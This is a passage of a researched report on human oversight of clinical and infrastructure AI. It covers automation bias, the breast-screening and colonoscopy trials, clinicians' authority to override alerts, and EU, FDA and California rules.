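An obvious objection is that the advice in these experiments is wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The share was 30% in the main part of the mammography experiment and 50% in the flawed half of the Pakistani trial. But the experiments measure the harm per error, and a hospital can combine that with its own error rate. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the sound model without heatmaps added 2.9 points and the biased one took away 11.3. If *e* is the share of cases with bad predictions, the AI helps on average when

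(1 − *e*) × 2.9 > *e* × 11.3,

which means an *e* below about 20%. At 5%, clinicians would gain about 2.2 points overall. The objection is therefore a good reason not to read the experiments as proof that AI advice does more harm than good. Live trials in breast screening measure that balance directly.

A low error rate is only a weak reason to think doctors would catch the errors that remain. Frequent mistakes make people wary, which is why Han and colleagues made only a quarter of their advice wrong. A tool that is right for weeks gives its users less practice at disagreeing with it, so each error could do more harm in a hospital than in an experiment. A tool with a low average error rate can also be wrong often in the cases where help matters most. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a model whose treatment advice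 was good overall but worse in complex cases. In such cases, unaided physicians chose the best treatment only 47% of the time, so they were poorly placed to correct the model.

A second objection is that participants have little reason to try. Ziadeh and Knoche found that many of the studies reporting automation bias used paid online workers, who judged matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Of the seven studies that gave experts a task matching their own work, three found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none.

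The medical experiments only partly fit this pattern. Wrong suggestions badly misled Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists as they read mammograms, but no patient depended on the answer, and a radiologist responsible for a real diagnosis might look more carefully. Most randomised trials of language models have used written cases too, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats findings from simulated reading experiments as a basis for further research, not as established effects.

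However, clinicians do not necessarily judge more carefully when the patients are real. The health workers in Nigeria saw real patients and still followed bad suggestions almost as often as good ones, although a physician made the final decision. A hospital could test its own staff more realistically by adding old scans with known diagnoses and deliberately wrong AI output to a radiologist's normal list. The radiologist would work under the usual pressure, and the wrong advice could not affect anyone's care.

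## Cancer screening: dividing the work between AI and doctors, and the effect on skill

Breast screening is a good place to measure whether AI does more good than harm in normal use, because programmes screen tens of thousands of women and cancer registries later show which of them had cancer.

### Why two radiologists read each mammogram

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. They can discuss difficult cases at a consensus meeting before deciding whether to recall a woman for more tests. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, a programme needs about 2,300 extra readings to find one more cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

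Two readers still miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a screening found nothing, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. In retrospective studies, 20–30% of them already showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

AI could reduce the work of screening by limiting second readings to scans that are likely to show cancer. It could also point out signs of cancer that a radiologist has overlooked.

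### How the MASAI trial sorted scans

Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested both ideas. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). In the AI group, the software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

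Lång and colleagues' analysis of the first 80,000 women shows how well the scores separated the scans.

| AI score | Radiologists | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10, excluding extra-high risk | Two | 2,385 | 72 | 33 |
| 10, extra-high risk | Two | 490 | 136 | 4 |

The 7% of scans with a score of 10 contained 85% of the cancers that the radiologists found. The table leaves out cancers they missed, so the trial also had to count interval cancers.

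Radiologists saw the risk score in their list of scans and again beside the image. For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on. Radiologists were instructed to do this only at the end of their reading. They therefore first examined the image knowing its risk score but not which areas the software found suspicious.

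The researchers deliberately showed the score early. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on scans they knew to be low-risk and to miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The design was meant to use the same influence that misled the 27 radiologists in the mammogram experiment when the suggestions were wrong.

Radiologists still rejected much of the software's advice. They were instructed to recall every woman whose scan was rated extra-high risk, except for obvious false positives. Across the whole trial, they recalled only 38.9% of these 655 women. In the first analysis, they recalled 189 of 490, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have raised the overall recall rate from 2.2% to 2.9%.

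### More cancers found with fewer readings

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, completed the results with two years of follow-up.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
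| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group and required 44% fewer readings. If a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, the reduction in readings saves about 970 hours.

The evidence on interval cancers is less clear. The researchers aimed to show that AI-supported reading would lead to at most 20% more of them. They observed 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore met its target but did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

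The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the next two years. Chance could account for part of this gap. Without AI, a later screening might have found some of the remaining 65 or so, and finding those earlier may still have helped. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those women would be overtreatment. These harmless cancers also raise the measured sensitivity, because each one counts as a correct detection.

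The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring on this point. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning that they had grown into surrounding tissue. The rest were in situ, meaning that they were still confined to where they began. Both groups had the same number of low-grade in situ cancers, which are the least likely to progress. But the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

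### What could change after the trial

The result depends on radiologists still looking carefully at scans with low scores. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study of ten British screening readers. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but it shows how a missing prompt can make a reader less likely to find a cancer. In MASAI, a scan with a low score also has no second reader to catch a missed cancer.

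The interval cancers counted in MASAI include any that radiologists missed for this reason, so the harm did not outweigh the benefit during the trial. However, 14 of the 16 radiologists in the first analysis had more than five years' experience. Lång and colleagues also warn that reliance on AI could grow once people consider it safe.

Software updates can also change the sorting. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of an AI model on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for the older one, whose version number matches the software in MASAI. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers. If a programme kept the same cut-off after the update, two readers would examine more of the cancers it finds, but the programme would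 have to check how many healthy women's scans also went to two readers.

### Germany's safety net: the radiologist judges first

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study that followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists still read every scan, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI.

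The software had two thresholds. Below the lower one, it tagged the scan "normal" in the radiologist's list. Above the higher one, it prepared a "safety net" prompt but showed nothing yet. In between, which was the case for about 40% of scans, it gave no opinion. A suspicious scan then went through these steps:

1. The radiologist read the scan without seeing any prompt.
2. If the radiologist judged it suspicious, the prompt stayed hidden because it had nothing to add.
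3. If the radiologist judged it unsuspicious, an alert appeared and showed where to look.
4. The radiologist reviewed the scan and accepted or rejected the suggestion.

The AI group consisted of 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist had read with the AI viewer.

| Safety net in the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| Scans above the higher threshold | 3,959 |
| Prompts shown | 2,233 |
| Prompts accepted | 1,077 |
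| Women recalled after an accepted prompt | 541 |
| Cancers diagnosed | 204 |

The prompt appeared for only one woman in 117, and one prompt in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists accepted 48% of the prompts, whereas clinicians accept about 20% of drug interaction warnings. Waiting for the radiologist's answer before showing a prompt avoided interruptions on 1,726 suspicious scans.

Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be too strong, because the other radiologist could have flagged some of them. It is also unclear how many of the 1,156 rejected prompts were right. The researchers planned to find out by following the women whose scans had triggered those prompts for two to three years.

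### When the AI speaks before the radiologist

The safety net appears only after the radiologist has made a judgement, but the "normal" tag is visible in the list beforehand. In the AI group, 59% of scans had this tag. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans and 30 seconds on those where the software gave no opinion. The shorter time may be sensible, or it may mean that they looked less carefully.

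The software also computed tags for the control group, where radiologists read without the AI viewer, which allows a rough check of whether the tag caused misses. Radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged scans in the AI group and 25 among 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group, or 16 more. The difference could be due to chance, because there were so few cancers, or to how radiologists chose which scans to read with AI. Even if the tag did cause 16 misses, the safety net probably found far more cancers.

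That freedom to choose also complicates PRAIM's main result. Some radiologists read all the "normal" scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest. The AI viewer at first lacked a synchronised zoom, and notes made in one viewer did not display well in the other at consensus meetings. Because of this switching, the AI group had more of the easy scans, and the researchers had to adjust their analysis.

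Before correction, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After correction, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, so detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), with no increase in recalls. The correction is in the right direction, because the easy scans had made AI look less useful than it was. But more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the correction, so MASAI's randomised result is stronger evidence.

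PRAIM's results also give more reason to worry about overtreatment than MASAI's. In situ cancers made up about 60% of the additional cancers found in PRAIM (0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women), compared with about 30% in MASAI (23 of 76).

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody read the scans tagged "normal", radiologists would have 57% fewer scans to read and the detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than without AI. A programme that did this would no longer be using AI as decision support for those women, and its radiologists would get little practice at recognising a normal scan.

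### Colonoscopy: AI marks polyps during the examination

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI software analyzes the video and marks possible polyps on the screen. Because the marks appear during the search, the endoscopist cannot easily judge the images before seeing them.

The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised this rate by 8.1 percentage points. This result does not show how well doctors search when the AI is off.

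Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied deskilling at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so doctors could not choose which patients to examine without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were getting used to the system.

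| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI was introduced | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancers found | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so they had already learned to search unaided. However, they found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before, so the decline, if it is real, may mostly involve smaller growths.

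### Did AI cause the decline?

The patients in the two periods differed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, but the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. After adjustment for age group and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period, so these differences do not explain the result. Other differences that the researchers did not record might explain it.

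Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who cautions that factors other than AI may have influenced the findings. Workload is one possibility. The study counted 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 1,382 afterwards, some with AI and some without, excluding the first 100 at each centre. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully whether or not they had used AI. With only 19 doctors, a change in the habits of a few could also have affected the average.

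Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the results differently in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They suggest that doctors who use a reliable tool move their attention to other work, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel, and that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong.

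Three of the study's authors replied that their work was meant to generate a hypothesis and that trials should now test it. They also pointed out that skill loss could make AI look better in a randomised trial than it is. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they start using AI, in 30% with it, and in 22% without it once they are used to it. A trial that compares days with and without AI would show a benefit of 8 percentage points, although detection with AI is only 2 points above the original rate.

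MASAI could have had the same problem, because the same radiologists read both groups' scans, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. But they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the control group, about the same rate as the programme had found before the trial, so there is little sign that reading with AI made them worse at reading without it.

### A Norwegian study finds no lasting loss

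*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies and measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Polyp of at least 5 mm found | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
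| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one (odds ratio 0.69) unlikely, but a fall from 28.3% to about 23% would still fit the data.

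The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from AI, perhaps because they paid it little attention, in which case it was unlikely to weaken their skills. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, where a decline might be greatest.

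Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. In both studies, doctors may have improved with ordinary practice, which could hide a loss caused by AI. The evidence so far therefore supports a possible short-term effect in experienced doctors who regularly use AI, but not a permanent loss of skill.

### What a loss of skill does to oversight

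Bainbridge's argument about plant operators also applies to doctors, whose power to overrule AI protects patients only if they can recognise when it is wrong. In screening, they need that skill both to reject false marks and to find what the software missed.

Suppose 100 patients have an adenoma, and a doctor working alone finds it in 60 of them. The AI marks it in 85, and the doctor accepts every correct mark and finds 60% of those it misses. If the doctor's own detection rate then falls by 21%, as in the Polish study, the results change as follows.

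| Patients whose adenoma the doctor finds | Before the loss of skill | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60 | 47 |
| With AI | 94 | 92 |

With AI, the loss of skill leads the doctor to miss adenomas in only two more patients in 100, and the doctor still finds far more adenomas than before AI arrived. A hospital that tracked only its results with AI would hardly notice the decline. If the system failed or the doctor moved to a clinic without it, 13 more patients in 100 would leave with an adenoma that the doctor would once have found.

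The example may understate the harm with AI, because the growths that software misses may also be harder for people to see. According to the Polish study, any loss of skill could also be greater for sessile serrated lesions, a type of polyp that takes more mental effort to detect. The study's detection rate did not include these lesions.

An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre in Britain describes two views of this trade-off. One is that a loss of human skill hardly matters if screening finds more cancers overall. The other is that a biased AI could repeat the same mistake on a huge scale if the people meant to supervise it put less effort into their own decisions. The example supports both views, since AI improves the average result but leaves the doctor less able to correct its mistakes.

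### Remedies and the evidence for them

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, either in routine work or on a simulator. Bainbridge proposed much the same for plant operators. No trial has yet shown that such practice preserves doctors' detection skills, and the Polish study gives some reason for doubt. After the introduction of AI, doctors in that study still performed 47% of colonoscopies without it, yet detection in those procedures fell. If AI caused the decline, working without it that often was not enough to prevent it. Doctors may also need feedback on what they missed, which they can get from recorded cases with known answers but not from ordinary examinations.

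Practicing without AI on real patients also means that doctors miss more adenomas. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points and a clinic switches it off for 100 of its 1,000 colonoscopies a year, about eight patients will leave with an adenoma that the doctor would have found with AI. Simulators avoid this risk to patients, though a doctor may search more carefully in a test than at the end of a long day.

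Hospitals could also separately measure performance with and without AI, as van de Sande and colleagues suggest. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes a similar proposal but treats it as a research question, because nobody knows how often to test or how large a change such an audit could detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, an audit would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI in each period. The Polish doctors averaged only 42 each before AI was introduced and 34 after. A hospital would therefore have to combine results from many doctors, which could hide one doctor's decline, or test each doctor on recorded cases.

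A safety net like PRAIM's might preserve skill better, since the radiologist has to search the scan before any prompt appears. This is a reasonable guess, because Eisemann and colleagues did not test the radiologists' unaided skill before and after they used the AI. The "normal" tags could reduce the benefit by encouraging radiologists to hurry through more than half of the scans.

Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving AI first to trainees and early-career doctors, because they benefited most. The risk is that these doctors will never learn to search properly by themselves. In a letter printed alongside one by van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite research in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on, and they recommend training sessions without it. However, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach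 and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better when working without it than those who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, who may have differed in other ways.

Breast screening has a related training problem. In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone, so in the AI group a newcomer could read only the 7% of scans with the highest scores. A programme that adopted this rule for every woman would need another way to teach new radiologists what a normal mammogram looks like.

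## Who may overrule the system: law and hospital rules

A nurse or doctor who spots a system's mistake still has to be allowed to act on it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was nearly prevented from doing so. He was helping out in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who coordinates the shift, told Hart to take her to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

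When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not working well enough, so a large amount of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not comment on the case but said it views AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

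This is Hart's account, and nobody can know whether the fluids would have harmed the patient. The alert may have been right, since a dialysis patient can also have sepsis. The trouble came from the hospital's protocol. IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports that the protocol called for Hart to begin treatment immediately, which turned an estimate of risk into an order. A more accurate model might have raised the same alert, but an exception for dialysis patients in the protocol would probably have prevented the argument.

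### Authority, time and staff

The software did not prevent Hart from overriding the alert, but his authority was limited because the charge nurse was directing his work. Their dispute ended only because a doctor happened to overhear it. The console operator at Marshall similarly had the final say on paper but was working alongside more influential colleagues.

An override also takes time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, but hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. That false-alert rate is good compared with most sepsis alerts, so the policy is reasonable if the hospital provides enough staff. If a nurse gets 12 alerts in a shift and each takes 15 minutes to check, the checks take three hours, about half of it spent on false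 alerts. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians, who still make the decisions, and that it tests and monitors the tools.

Advisory Board (2024) reports on a union survey in which 40% of nurses at facilities with predictive scores said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement. A hospital may want to keep the original score for later review, so it matters more whether the nurse can record a disagreement and act on it. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* describes an August 2026 survey of 202 nurses by Black Book Research, a market-research firm, in which only 38% felt safe overriding AI and 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions. Even if the sample was random, the 38% figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

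### What nurses told AI Now

The AI Now Institute, a policy research centre critical of the AI industry, published a more detailed account in November 2026. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, Wells and Park (2026) argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible for the tools' errors. The report opens with "Susan", a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences, who spends a week looking for someone with the power to override the scheduling software.

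El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that the evidence came from eight focus groups with 16 nurses and a workshop with about 60. All belonged to National Nurses United, a union that campaigns against the way hospitals use AI. Wells and Park acknowledge they cannot tell how common the experiences are.

Much of the criticism concerns Timpani, scheduling software that the hospital company HCA Healthcare developed with Palantir and uses in more than 130 hospitals. Timpani gives no clinical advice, but it affects how many nurses are on the ward to question an alert. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri said that nobody at his facility could change the published schedule, which a team in Nashville controlled, and that staff could reach that team only through the app. HCA replied that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients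 need it. It also said that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union were not a reasonable measure of the software's effect.

Both accounts could be true, because a manager may have the power to change a schedule while the nurses on the ward do not know whom to ask. For a nurse working at 3 a.m., that is little better than having no override.

WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) reports on a December protest and a union survey of 256 Timpani users, which found that the software made understaffed shifts more likely. Palantir had earlier called the union's claims baseless and said its software helps hospitals get patients into beds sooner and prevents deaths. Neither side's figures come from an independent comparison of wards before and after they began using the software.

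### Article 14 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 is mainly a design rule that requires the provider, usually the company that makes the system, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds some safeguards into the product and may leave others for the hospital or utility to put in place. Article 14's fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable the people overseeing it to do.

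| Article 14(4) | What the person must be able to do | What this could mean in practice |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Nurses know what share of sepsis cases the alert misses |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Radiologists practise on cases with wrong advice |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Staff know that a score of 60 is not a 60% risk |
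| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A nurse can withhold fluids that an alert has prompted |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A grid operator can switch off a faulty assistant |

Point (b) is the weakest, because being aware of a bias does little to prevent it, as the trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggested. A provider might try to satisfy the point with a warning in the manual.

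Point (d) is more useful, but some outputs are hard to reverse once staff have acted on them. For example, a litre of fluid is hard to remove from a patient whose kidneys have failed. Staff have to be able to override the system before such treatments start, so a protocol that starts treatment on the alert alone undermines the override.

The stop button in point (e) makes most sense for machines that act. A stopped warning system is not necessarily in a safe state, as the silent altitude warning at Guam showed. Stopping an alert safely would mean notifying everyone who relies on it that it is off and starting a substitute, such as more frequent checks by nurses.

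### What Article 26 asks of hospitals and utilities

Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act* that the article requires hospitals to follow the provider's instructions, make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative, monitor the system's performance and keep its logs. Hospitals must also assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

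That phrase covers most of what Hart lacked. Authority means a nurse can refuse to follow an alert without first persuading a superior. Support could reasonably include enough staff to give nurses time to check alerts, though the Act sets no staffing level. Article 26 also requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work, which addresses the complaint that new tools arrive unannounced.

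A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

### Which systems count, and when

Under the EU AI Act, medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. EU device law requires that assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the category includes most sepsis alerts and cancer-detection tools. The Act separately lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk.

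For infrastructure, the list covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It does not include oil pipelines or chemical plants, so leak-detection AI on a line like the one at Marshall would be high-risk only if it came under another part of the Act, such as the rules on machinery.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed all these duties. National Law Review reports that those for listed uses, including critical infrastructure, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, those for medical devices now start on 2 August 2028. The European Commission must also specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equal or better protection, so that the AI Act's overlapping requirements no longer apply.

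The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component" to systems that their provider intends to use to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety. It excludes systems that solely assist users or optimise performance. A tool that ranks switching plans for a power grid might or might not qualify. If its maker describes it as a way to use lines more efficiently, it may not be covered by the oversight rules, even though a bad plan could overload those lines.

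### The American exemption for software a doctor can check

US law uses human oversight to decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or a monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
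3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

A program that suggests a lower dose and shows the kidney test and guideline behind the suggestion can meet the conditions. A program that marks tumours on a mammogram fails the first condition, however well its results are explained.

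The fourth condition assumes that a professional who can review the basis for a recommendation will do so and will notice a mistake. The experiments with deliberately wrong advice give little support for this assumption, except where the basis is a plain fact. The condition also depends on the maker's intent, so software could meet it even if clinicians on a busy ward never open the explanation.

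The FDA recognised part of this problem in its 2022 guidance, which put software for urgent decisions outside the exemption because people in a hurry have less time to check advice and tend to rely on it more. Its examples of regulated devices included software that detects sepsis or stroke and alerts staff. The FDA also expected exempt software to offer a list of options rather than one specific answer.

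In January 2026 the FDA relaxed that last point. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This removes an incentive to add poor options to a list just to avoid regulation. The change may not make the advice less safe, since the radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses followed wrong answers more often than those who saw a single diagnosis. But if the software wrongly treats only one option as appropriate, the display gives the doctor no alternative.

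### California protects the judgement but not the person

The FDA regulates products, while US states license clinicians and hospitals. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, decided on several bills about matters that fall between federal and state regulation. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) summarises the bills.

| Bill | Result | What it means for overrides |
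|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 | Law from January 2027 | Hospitals and clinics must take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement |
| SB 503 | Law from January 2027 | Developers must give hospitals information on a system's uses, performance and risks of bias |
| SB 947 | Law from July 2027 | Employers may not discipline or dismiss anyone on software output alone |
| AB 2575 | Vetoed | Would have banned retaliation against clinicians who override a system |

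AB 1979 also bans hospitals from using AI to carry out clinical tasks that require a licence. Its central duty is vague, and boards and courts have yet to decide what "reasonable steps" are. A hospital whose protocol orders fluids after every sepsis alert, with no exceptions, might be in breach. Neither the bill's author nor the nurses' union could name a current practice that the bill would stop, according to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*. The state hospital association stayed neutral on the bill and agreed that clinicians should have the final say.

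The June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) went further. It would have let staff request a list of every decision-support system in use, with a summary of how each worked and how its makers had validated it. It would also have barred employers from punishing a worker "based solely" on a decision to override or follow the system.

A committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, worried that an earlier draft of the bill would shield workers from any professional accountability. The amended bill limited the protection to cases where a worker was punished solely for the override, and it kept the worker's duty to meet the standard of care. Newsom gave the difficulty of applying the "solely" test as one reason for his veto. He also objected that the state's labour commissioner, who would have heard complaints, had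 no expertise in clinical standards.

Both objections have some force. An employer could defeat a "solely" test by finding a second complaint, such as late paperwork, and a labour official cannot easily judge whether a patient needed fluids. A panel of clinicians could answer the medical question first and leave the commissioner to decide whether the employer retaliated. In Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Azra Bihorac points out that the veto message left out the bill's other important clause, on who pays when the system is wrong.

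### What unions have negotiated

Some nurses have won protections directly from their employers. At UC Davis Health, the union contract allowed Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, to request a formal discussion before the hospital introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs. She told Scientific American that managers had few clear answers about how quickly nurses should respond to its alerts. The discussion did not prevent the pilot, but it let her raise important questions before the device was in use. The hospital dropped BioButton after about a year because its alerts had no clear advantage over the existing monitoring.

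Nurses at Keck Medicine in Los Angeles threatened to picket over software that rates how much care each patient needs. Becker's Hospital Review's *'I don't ever trust Epic to be correct'* reports that managers then issued a memo saying only a registered nurse could make the final decision on nursing hours. The memo is clearer than anything in AB 1979 because it specifies the decision and who makes it. But a memo is easier to withdraw than a contract. CalMatters' *Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026) reports that the California Nurses Association began contract talks for 25,000 Kaiser nurses in July, with AI likely to be an issue.

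### Guidance for grids and plants

Control rooms have older rules on authority. US pipeline companies, for instance, must define who can direct or overrule the person at the console. American utilities have mainly voluntary guidance on AI.

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from countries including Australia, Britain, Canada and Germany published principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. They advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a task needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The agencies warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, a concern Bainbridge raised in 1983. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

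The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American power industry research organisation, is trying to turn such principles into tests. T&D World reports that EPRI's initiative, SAFERai.power, will produce a framework of failure modes and levels of autonomy, templates for vendors and utilities to document a system's risks, and an open-source assessment toolkit. More than 25 organisations have joined, including large utilities, Microsoft, NVIDIA and NERC, the grid reliability body.

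A shared toolkit would spare each utility from inventing its own test, and outsiders could inspect it if it were open source. But the companies that sell and buy the systems are helping to write the toolkit, and nobody has to use it. It would improve oversight most if its templates recorded how often operators caught a wrong recommendation in a simulator, as well as whether the design includes an operator.

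### Who answers when oversight fails

A rule that puts a person in charge also identifies someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Ji (2026) makes the related point in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that an operator may remain responsible for the final decision while the system changes what they pay attention to and how confident they feel.

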